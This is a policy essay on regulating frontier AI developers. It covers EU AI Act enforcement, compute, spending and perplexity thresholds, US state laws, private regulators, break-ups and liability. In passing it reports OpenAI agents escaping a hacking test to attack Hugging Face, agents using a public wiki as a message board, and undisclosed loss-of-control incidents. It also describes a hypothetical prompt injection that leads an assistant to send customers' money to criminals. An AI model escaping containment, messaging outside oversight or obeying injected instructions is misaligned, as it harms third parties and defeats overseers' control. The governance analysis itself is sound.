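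In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their security and risk assessments. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies could have ignored these questions if they had come from a regulator without legal powers.

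One case has already raised the question of whether OpenAI reported an incident promptly. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. If the company filed the report only at the end of that time, it is hard to call the report prompt, though agents leaving messages on a wiki may not meet the definition of a serious incident.

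On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. It has announced no measure nearly as severe since. The EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic had offered access to Mythos before the AI Office could demand it, so the testing is weak evidence of what the new powers can achieve.

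Four months is a short time to judge by. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act within months of the strictest duties taking effect, and that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urge the EU to go beyond requests and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. They also want officials to be able to verify the training compute and test results that companies declare. This is a good point, since a provider that understates its compute might never enter the tier, and only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

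### Models that escape during testing

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents the Commission is asking about. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. If an unreleased model breaks out of a test and attacks another company, its developer can argue that the Act did not yet apply.

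The Commission can counter that the Act covers some activity before a model's release. The duty to assess systemic risks includes risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify can begin before training has finished. Neither would make much sense if the Act applied only after release. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exempt some models that a company uses only internally, but state that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

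The Commission's position seems strong if the agent ran on a model already for sale in the EU, because the exemption applies before release. It is weaker if the agent ran on a prototype. The Commission declined to tell reporters which versions of the models were available in the EU, although the answer could determine how far its powers extend.

This uncertainty weakens the case for the tier as the law now stands. If the duties exist because of dangerous capability, a model needs supervision as soon as it has that capability, which is why Mehta's proposal starts with internal systems. A court may eventually settle how far the AI Act already covers such systems, but lawmakers could do so sooner and more clearly.

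### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before enforcement began. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. High-risk is a separate category based mostly on a system's use, such as choosing job applicants. The amendments did not change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations or delay the start of the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

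The amending law changed the standing of codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. The law states that codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity. Providers can still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, but signing it does not prove compliance.

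The AI Office's responsibilities also grew. It already supervised AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. It now supervises systems whose provider and model developer are separate companies in the same group, with some exceptions. It also supervises AI built into platforms and search engines designated as very large under the Digital Services Act, a group that has included ChatGPT since August. It can inspect a company's premises when supervising these systems, a power that the articles on models do not mention.

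For ChatGPT, the Commission is supposed to start from the risk assessment and audit that the Digital Services Act requires of OpenAI. But officials need the company's consent to use information gathered under that law to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa. The rule protects companies from facing a second case because of evidence they had to hand over for another purpose. It could also force officials who learn of a dangerous model while examining a search product to request the same facts again.

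### Two meanings of systemic risk

In banking, systemic risk is the danger that one firm's failure will spread losses to others. In the AI Act, the term means large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. If a developer went bankrupt and thousands of businesses lost a harmless but useful model overnight, a bank supervisor would recognise a systemic event, but the Act's top tier has no duty that addresses it. The Act is meant for a model that helps people build biological weapons, even if its developer is profitable and has enough cash to satisfy a bank supervisor. It therefore requires developers to test their models and report incidents, but not to hold capital or prepare a wind-down plan.

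The meanings overlap a little. The Act's recitals mention disruption of critical sectors, and a model's reach among businesses counts towards designation. An outage that seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure could also be a reportable incident, although most outages end within hours. The Commission could designate a moderately capable model because thousands of hospitals and factories use it. The top tier would then require its provider to test and secure the model and report incidents, but not to keep the service running.

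## The case for designating the developer rather than the model or service

A developer can endanger the public without selling anything dangerous. It might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check on risky decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules about models would miss all these failures. They want the law to designate the company itself, based on a trait such as its yearly spending on AI research. The company's duties would then cover how it trains, tests, guards and uses its models, including those it never sells.

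Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast drugs with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its own processes, so much of American financial law applies to the bank. AI developers resemble banks in this respect because they keep changing their models and the software around them. The comparison with banks works well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but an open-weight model is more like a drug, since the developer loses control of it once people have downloaded it.

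Testing models one at a time can also miss what they can do together. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent with no secret knowledge about pathogens, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own test, but someone with access to both could do far more harm than with either alone.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is good evidence for designating the developer. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack. The complaint, summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days after escaping from a test of their hacking skills. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

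OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but the reply also suggests that all the leading developers need supervision. The failures involved isolation and monitoring, which a company arranges for itself, and testing the models already on sale would not have found them.

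Designating the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust existing models, combine them and give them new tools. A duty to publish test results for every "new" model would either cover trivial changes or miss important ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals, and again when they decide on anything likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whatever the company calls it. They leave open what the duties should be, which could range from publishing information to constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

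### Rules about how people use AI

A law can instead regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. The bill did not pass, but legislators had proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states.

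A narrower bill could avoid that result. It is harder to answer the objection that a model's users cannot retrain it and would probably not notice if it had learned to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some rules on how models are used, but not as the main protection against the most advanced systems.

### Training compute as a trigger

Lawmakers who want to regulate models have mostly used training compute as the trigger, since developers can measure it and estimate it in advance. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, by contrast, would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

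A high threshold also spares small companies. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million, which few start-ups can afford.

The evidence against using compute as a threshold has grown, however. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations. Many used considerably less. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may still have used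 more than 10²⁶.

If they did, a law covering every developer with at least one model above 10²⁶ would still cover Anthropic, but a duty limited to models above the threshold would miss most of what the company released that year. This is a good reason to designate the developer even if the trigger remains a measure of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a hybrid a sensible intermediate step.

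*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Epoch AI makes such estimates by combining the trend in models' capabilities with data on their training compute and estimating statistically how much of the improvement came from better software. At a sixfold rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ within sixteen months, so a developer could reach it without crossing even the EU's threshold. Regulators could lower the thresholds to keep up, but lower thresholds would also cover models that used a lot of compute inefficiently.

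Training has also changed. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then improve its behaviour in post-training, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, pretraining used about 99% of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 observers put post-training at 10–20% and expected its share to rise.

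OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding. Yet it was almost certainly too small to meet the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. The larger o1 also gave better answers when it used more computing power to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

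Capabilities improved almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the timing to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Pretraining still matters, though. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), OpenAI's own data show its pretraining improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A threshold that counted only one stage of training would have missed much of the progress in one period or the other.

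It is also difficult to decide which computation to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data for it. The model exceeds California's threshold only if the operations used to generate the data are counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about training runs that fail and restart, models that keep learning in use, and training methods that an earlier, larger model invented. Lawmakers can answer each question, but states may answer differently, and developers will look for the most convenient reading. California's SB 53 answers one of them by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run.

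### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a different measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. For a text of N tokens, let p₁ be the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Then:

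log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower log-perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is about 0.69. Its perplexity is e raised to that power, which is 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki, a scientist at OpenAI, wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. He expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. These limits on development would be voluntary, but a legislature could use the same measure to decide which developers to designate.

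Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure because it improves when training methods do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a personal comment by a member of the evaluation group METR that makes this point. A company that found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the operations could stay under a compute threshold, but the model's perplexity would be unchanged.

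Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss (the sum in the formula before dividing by N) of 900. If one splits the text into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, the first has a log-perplexity of 0.72, while the second gets 0.60 and appears to have crossed Pachocki's range. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this. Companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, whereas OpenAI used its own code.

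凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. The first is that perplexity doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

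Kaplan also warns that a developer could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the finished model. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

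Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but OpenAI's figures support the first objection. thezvi reads them as showing that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the company's products improved a great deal. Pachocki proposed "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so the two scientists may not disagree much. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

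How much research speeds up depends more on the company than on any one model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. A regulator could not measure any of these from a copy of the model alone and would need continuing access to the company.

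### Spending on research as a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A new laboratory with no sales would qualify if it spent enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan think only five to ten American companies develop models at the frontier. Legislators can follow companies' budgets more easily than changes in training methods, and the list of leading companies probably changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

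A company could try to avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already treats related companies as one for some purposes, for example through common-control tests in banking. An attempt would also be obvious because there are so few companies to watch. These arguments are convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for a partner that a developer funds without controlling.

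Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies below the threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, computing work that costs $1 billion now could cost under $170 million next year, so a spending threshold becomes outdated for the same reason as a compute threshold. They reply that the leading companies would still need their own rules, because those companies would be the first to encounter new dangers. For the rest, they recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, and admit they have no very good answer.

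What counts as research spending is also open to argument. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to separate work that makes AI more capable from safety research and other activities, so that only the first is limited. They expect companies to relabel their work, and they note that counting everything an AI company does would be simpler and harder to evade. That would be a poor rule for limiting research, because it would restrict safety work too. It seems better as a trigger for designation, since designation alone would not require a company to stop any research.

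### State laws and federal drafts

American lawmakers have mostly combined a measure of the model with a measure of the company:

| Law or proposal | Which developers it covers |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Any that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, including affiliates |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million |
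| ARI's blueprint | Those with a model of at least 10²⁶ operations that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Those that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research |

Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and no products would escape SB 53's fullest duties, although it could train the same models as OpenAI. The first version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed instead covered developers that had spent $100 million on training compute, which fits the purpose better. The final law assigns oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

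Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, which is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan want.

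Yet SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because the law mainly concerns catastrophes, defined as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law's trigger was not the problem, since OpenAI is large enough to face its fullest duties. California has had to sue OpenAI under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead. Designating the right developer therefore achieves little if its duties are too narrow to cover incidents like this one.

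Governor Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the state released its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

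There is no comparable federal law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a blueprint for one, OpenAI's in June 2026, and Congress is considering several measures, including a draft Great American AI Act. The Trump administration regularly blocks new models from being released without specifying its criteria, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that published its own blueprint in August.

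ARI's plan resembles bank supervision. Government examiners would test models and inspect each company's safety practices, with a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's oversight of the largest banks. The rules would cover models that a company uses only internally. Companies would report every quarter on how far they had automated AI research, and would report important changes within four business days. Officials could halt dangerous work in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

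ARI concedes that compute is an imperfect measure. It would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities. Given Anthropic's figures for 2026, the first review should come early. ARI's standards also apply to "covered AI models", so the regime could cover a developer but not some of its most capable models.

### One company or three

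Which companies come under each rule can depend on how ownership is divided. An invented company, Alder, runs a cloud, develops a frontier model and sells an assistant that shops and books travel through other businesses. Three other invented companies divide the same work. Birch runs the cloud, Cedar develops the model and runs it on Birch's cloud, and Dorn sells the assistant, which uses Cedar's model. The products and customers are the same in both cases, and the user numbers have held steady for three years.

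| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | €600 billion | €360 billion | €200 billion | €40 billion |
| Yearly EU turnover | €18 billion | €12 billion | €4 billion | €2 billion |
| Training compute of its model | 2 × 10²⁶ | None | 2 × 10²⁶ | None |
| Monthly EU users of the assistant | 60 million | None | None | 60 million |
| Yearly EU business users of the assistant | 15,000 | None | None | 15,000 |

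The existing laws, and a score like the one for global banks with an invented cut-off of 1,000 points, give these results:

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | Presumed gatekeeper for the assistant, cloud only after an investigation | Only after an investigation | Not covered | Only after an investigation |
| AI Act, top tier | Model covered | Not covered | Model covered | Not covered |
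| SB 53 | Fullest duties | Not covered | Fullest duties | Not covered |
| Bank-style score | 1,900, designated | 800, not designated | 600, not designated | 500, not designated |

Under the Digital Markets Act, Dorn has enough users but is below both financial thresholds. Alder offers an identical assistant, but its cloud business helps it meet those thresholds. Cedar is not covered because selling access to a model is not a service the Act lists.

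The AI Act covers both models in the same way. But the AI Office would also supervise Alder's assistant, because Alder developed the model behind it. National authorities would normally supervise Dorn's assistant, unless the Commission designated it as a very large search engine.

SB 53 seems equally neutral with these numbers, but different numbers could change the companies' duties. If the model brought in only $300 million a year, Cedar would lose the fullest duties, while Alder would keep them because its cloud revenue counts. If a better method cut the training compute to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and neither company had a larger model, both would drop out of SB 53 but stay in the EU's top tier.

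For the bank-style score, suppose the cloud has 24% of its market, the model 18% and the assistant 15%, and each market counts for a third. Alder gets (24 + 18 + 15) / 3 = 19%, or 1,900 points. The other three also total 1,900 points between them, but none reaches 1,000. A supervisor would therefore designate only Alder.

That would be a mistake, because if Birch's cloud fails, Cedar's model and Dorn's assistant stop too. Birch's failure would do about as much damage as Alder's. A better score would add to each company's own points those of every service that depends on it. Birch would then have 1,900 points and Cedar 1,100, enough to designate both, while Dorn would still have 500. The supervisor would need a register of who depends on whom, like the one European financial firms keep.

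Even with the better score, some incidents could go unreported when two companies share the work. Suppose Cedar updates its model after testing it without Dorn's payment tools, and the new version is more likely to obey instructions hidden in a web page. Dorn's assistant then starts sending customers' money to criminals. Dorn can see the odd payments, but the AI Act's top tier requires only Cedar to report them, and Cedar cannot see Dorn's records. Alder would have both the records and the duty to report, and the AI Office could demand everything from it.

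Common-control tests would not help, because Birch, Cedar and Dorn have different owners. Safety depends on the whole system around a model, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, and that system can extend beyond the company that built the model. A law could require Cedar to test updates with its largest customers' tools and to make those customers report incidents. Dorn might object to giving its records to a supplier that could launch a rival assistant. Because Cedar is not a gatekeeper, the Digital Markets Act would not stop it from using those records to do so.

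## The case against a special tier for dominant firms

Under every proposal so far, a public authority would single out certain companies, services or models and supervise them closely. Critics disagree about what to do instead. Some want the agencies that already oversee hospitals, banks and employers to deal with AI in their own fields. Others would license private regulators, break up the largest companies, or let the courts respond after harm occurs.

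### Regulating uses

A lender that rejects an applicant because of her race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Supporters of use-based regulation think the law should focus on such decisions, because that is where people get hurt. The agencies that oversee lending, medicine or hiring already know normal practice in their fields, while a new AI supervisor would have to learn it. Rules about uses also cover harmful products from small companies, which a tier for dominant firms would miss.

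*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes Britain's version of this approach. In a March 2023 white paper, the government left AI to existing regulators and wanted Parliament to set only broad principles. Vipra and Korinek want hiring, credit and financial advice to follow the same rules whether a person or an AI does the work, even if some fields then use less AI. But they want this in addition to regulating the leading developers.

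The best reply is that AI could cause too many harms to handle one at a time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a purely use-based system, the police would have to deal with each fraud, and the developer would have little or no duty to prevent more, even though one change to the model might stop most of them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares AI with electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through rules for the products that run on it.

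Some incidents also involve no user. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's own test, so no bank, hospital or employer was using them and no sector's regulator was responsible for them. Rules about uses therefore seem insufficient, but they still seem necessary, because a supervisor of AI developers would be poorly placed to decide whether a model is good enough to read X-rays.

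### Licensed private bodies

Ball also co-wrote the proposal to designate developers by their research spending. He agrees that the few companies at the frontier need special oversight, but he objects to a central government regulator.

Ball argues that such a regulator would attract lobbying from every group whose income AI threatens. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could press it for rules that protect their own work. A Nevada bill, for example, would have required licensed professionals to review some of what AI produces. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly.

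Ball also doubts that an agency would get the money and technology it needs. The US Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls on AI chips, a policy with support in both parties, yet he found it short of funds and reliant on outdated computer systems.

His alternative starts with a government commission whose members would include outside experts and the heads of technical agencies. The commission would license several private bodies that had shown technical and legal competence and independence from industry. Each body would write its own safety and security standards. A developer could join one body or none. Each body would audit its members every year and certify those that met its standards.

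Certification would protect the developer from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. Ball compares this with telephone companies, which do not have to compensate people their customers defraud by phone. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, or harm from a developer's own use of a model, so victims of an attack like the one on Hugging Face could still sue. Ball would also accept a narrower version that protects developers fully only when the damage is below a limit such as $500 million.

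A developer that stopped meeting the standards could lose its certificate. If a private body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose legal protection. Ball wants this threat to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body. Suppose a developer would save $5 million a year by using a lenient body, and its legal protection is worth $1 billion. If the body has a 1% chance of losing its licence each year, the developer's average yearly loss is $10 million, so a stricter body is the better choice. If the chance is only 0.2%, the average loss is $2 million, and the developer does better with the lenient body.

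The chance that a certifying body would lose its licence might well be low. Revocation would expose the blameless companies it had certified to lawsuits along with the guilty one, and a body that had certified most of the leading developers could become too important to close. Ball himself calls revocation a blunt instrument and reserves it for serious misconduct.

He expects private money, including donations, to pay for the bodies, and suggests limits on staff with industry ties. But he sets no rule about who may fund them. This is a serious gap, because a developer could become its own auditor's main source of income. And because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that fears audits more than lawsuits can stay out.

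### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark would make private regulation compulsory. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which their scheme would cover.) They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while the industry bodies that could write them do not answer to voters. Their scheme divides the work. For the risk of biological weapons, it would run roughly like this:

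1. The government sets the result it wants, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
2. Companies that want to become private regulators show a panel of experts that their tests can tell whether a model meets this standard. The government licenses several of them.
3. Each developer must hire one of the licensed regulators and pay its fees. It can compare prices and switch.
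4. The private regulator turns the government's goal into detailed requirements, tests the developer's models and penalizes violations.
5. The government checks the results. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a private regulator whose methods fall short. Fraud or bribery would also cost a regulator its licence.

The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, because all of them have to achieve the result the government sets. Hadfield and Clark hope that this competition will draw investors and engineers into the business of testing AI. A partial precedent is FINRA, a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But Hadfield points out that FINRA has no competitor.

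China provides some evidence that governments can write technical rules themselves. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. This test is precise enough for any developer to follow, but it is much easier to write than a test of whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons.

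A government might want to reward private regulators for good work on top of the fees they earn. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to work out how. In its model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing methods, and AI companies see that choice before they decide how careful to be. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch doesn't work in this model, because companies behave safely when they face a good regulator, so the regulator catches nobody and never recovers its costs.

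Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour. Suppose the reward is $3 million and good testing costs an extra $1 million. A careful regulator keeps $2 million, while a careless one keeps the full $3 million unless the government notices what it missed. The careless regulator earns more on average if the government notices less than a third of the time, so officials would still need to be able to recognise an unsafe model.

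The small number of frontier developers is probably a bigger problem. Hadfield and Clark argue that a government could oversee five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies. At the frontier, however, there are only about five leading developers. If three private regulators shared them, at least one would have no more than a single client, and would probably close if that client left. Officials would also be supervising three regulators to avoid supervising five companies, which saves little work. (The model that Bova and colleagues built has 50 regulators and 50 companies.)

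Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market. They also note that private checking failed under weak public oversight at the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and at Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Their scheme seems better suited to fields with many companies, such as hiring software.

### Breaking up the largest companies

Supporters of structural separation object that supervision leaves a dominant company intact. A company that owns a cloud, a model and an assistant always has a reason to favour its own products, and a supervisor has to catch it each time. Separate owners would not have that motive. Officials who rely on a giant company to carry out its duties may also come to prefer that it stays dominant. Researchers at the AI Now Institute want a form of separation that would ban cloud providers from the market for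 foundation models.

Separating the layers would split the hypothetical company Alder into three companies, Birch, Cedar and Dorn. Birch would keep the cloud but no longer own a model, so it would have less reason to treat Cedar's competitors badly. But Cedar's model would be as dangerous as before and would still stop working if Birch's cloud failed, so someone would still have to supervise Cedar for safety.

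Splitting one developer into competitors is a more expensive remedy. A model is easy to copy, so both successors could start with the same one, but each would have to pay to train its next one. In the earlier example, a developer with $1 billion in training costs had an average cost of $2 per batch of answers. Two successors with half the sales each would have an average cost of $3. Because of these economies of scale, Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating the leading developers like public utilities, with rules on prices, quality and equal access.

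Concentration may even make AI safer. Vipra and Korinek suggest that developers in a concentrated market may give more weight to the risks of accidents and misuse. Suppose an accident would cost the AI industry $10 billion in lost sales. One of five equal developers would lose $2 billion, while a monopolist would lose the full $10 billion and so have more reason to prevent the accident. Competitors also race each other to market, and in the model that Bova and colleagues use, the company that skips precautions usually gets there first. Each may therefore skip them even when society would be better off if all of them took care.

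A few companies are also easier to watch than many. Ball notes that the law lets the government keep track of frontier development without much more capacity, because so few firms do it. Inspectors could regularly visit five laboratories, but probably not fifty.

These are decent arguments against splitting developers, but they do not show that concentration is safe without supervision. A monopolist takes account of its own losses, which could be tiny compared with the harm from a pandemic that its model helped start. Two rivals can race as hard as five, and merging American developers would not slow Chinese ones. The arguments also have little force against separating the layers, because if Google had to sell its AI laboratory, there would be as many frontier developers as before.

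### Waiting for the courts

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmakers should usually leave a new technology alone until it has caused harm. Courts can then apply the general law on fraud, negligence, contracts and consumer protection. For example, an online shop that shows customers a fake countdown timer already breaks the law against deception, so Dickinson sees no need for a special law on manipulative web design.

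The central argument, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that good rules depend on knowledge scattered among millions of people, including which risks each of them would accept, and no legislature can collect it all. A law written too early forces companies to follow a guess. They build what the law allows, and nobody finds out whether a different design would have worked better. Dickinson also expects large companies to help write the rules and to afford compliance more easily than small ones.

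Early laws are hard to correct, too. In the 1980s Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to deal with hacking. Decades later, prosecutors used it against a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for personal reasons in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court ruled for him six to three in 2021, noting that the government's reading would make it a crime to embellish an online dating profile.

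New training methods have already made training-compute thresholds less reliable, which supports this worry. Dickinson prefers broad standards, such as reasonable care, because courts can apply them to facts that nobody foresaw. But a designation regime can also use standards, as the EU AI Act does with its definition of high-impact capabilities.

Courts are a weak remedy for very large harms. If a developer worth $200 billion caused $2 trillion in damage, its victims could recover about a tenth of their losses. The threat of a lawsuit would give such a company far too little reason to be careful, and compensation cannot undo deaths. Delay can also make a technology harder to change. Bova and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma: governments know little about a technology while it is still easy to change, and it has become entrenched by the time they know more.

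Hadfield proposes a middle course. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose their training methods, tests and known risks, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. Officials could then learn about the technology before writing rules for it, which partly answers the argument from Hayek. But business customers could buy only registered models, and the government could suspend a registration if it found a serious danger. Dickinson, who opposes making innovators ask permission in advance, would probably object to that power, which goes well beyond collecting information.

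### Fears of a weak state and of a strong one

The critics disagree about the courts and lobbying. Dickinson trusts judges to adapt old law to AI, but Ball wants to shield certified developers from many of the same lawsuits, because judges and juries without expertise would otherwise set the first safety standards. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape new rules in their own favour, while Ball thinks they have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors and worries more about lobbying by other industries and professions.

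The critics disagree even more about government. Supporters of break-ups think it is too weak to control a dominant company left intact, yet their remedy needs a government strong enough to defeat that company in court and break it up. Dickinson fears that governments will use their power to stop valuable experiments. Use-based regulation relies on the expertise of existing agencies, but Dickinson considers those agencies slow and easy to capture.

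Ball expects a central regulator to lack money and technology but to have enough power to hold back the whole industry. Both problems can occur together, because an agency that cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one may block both or approve both. But the remedy for one problem can worsen the other. A bigger budget would help a weak agency, but it would also make an overbearing one more effective. Narrowing the agency's legal powers would limit overreach but leave a weak agency with even less to work with.

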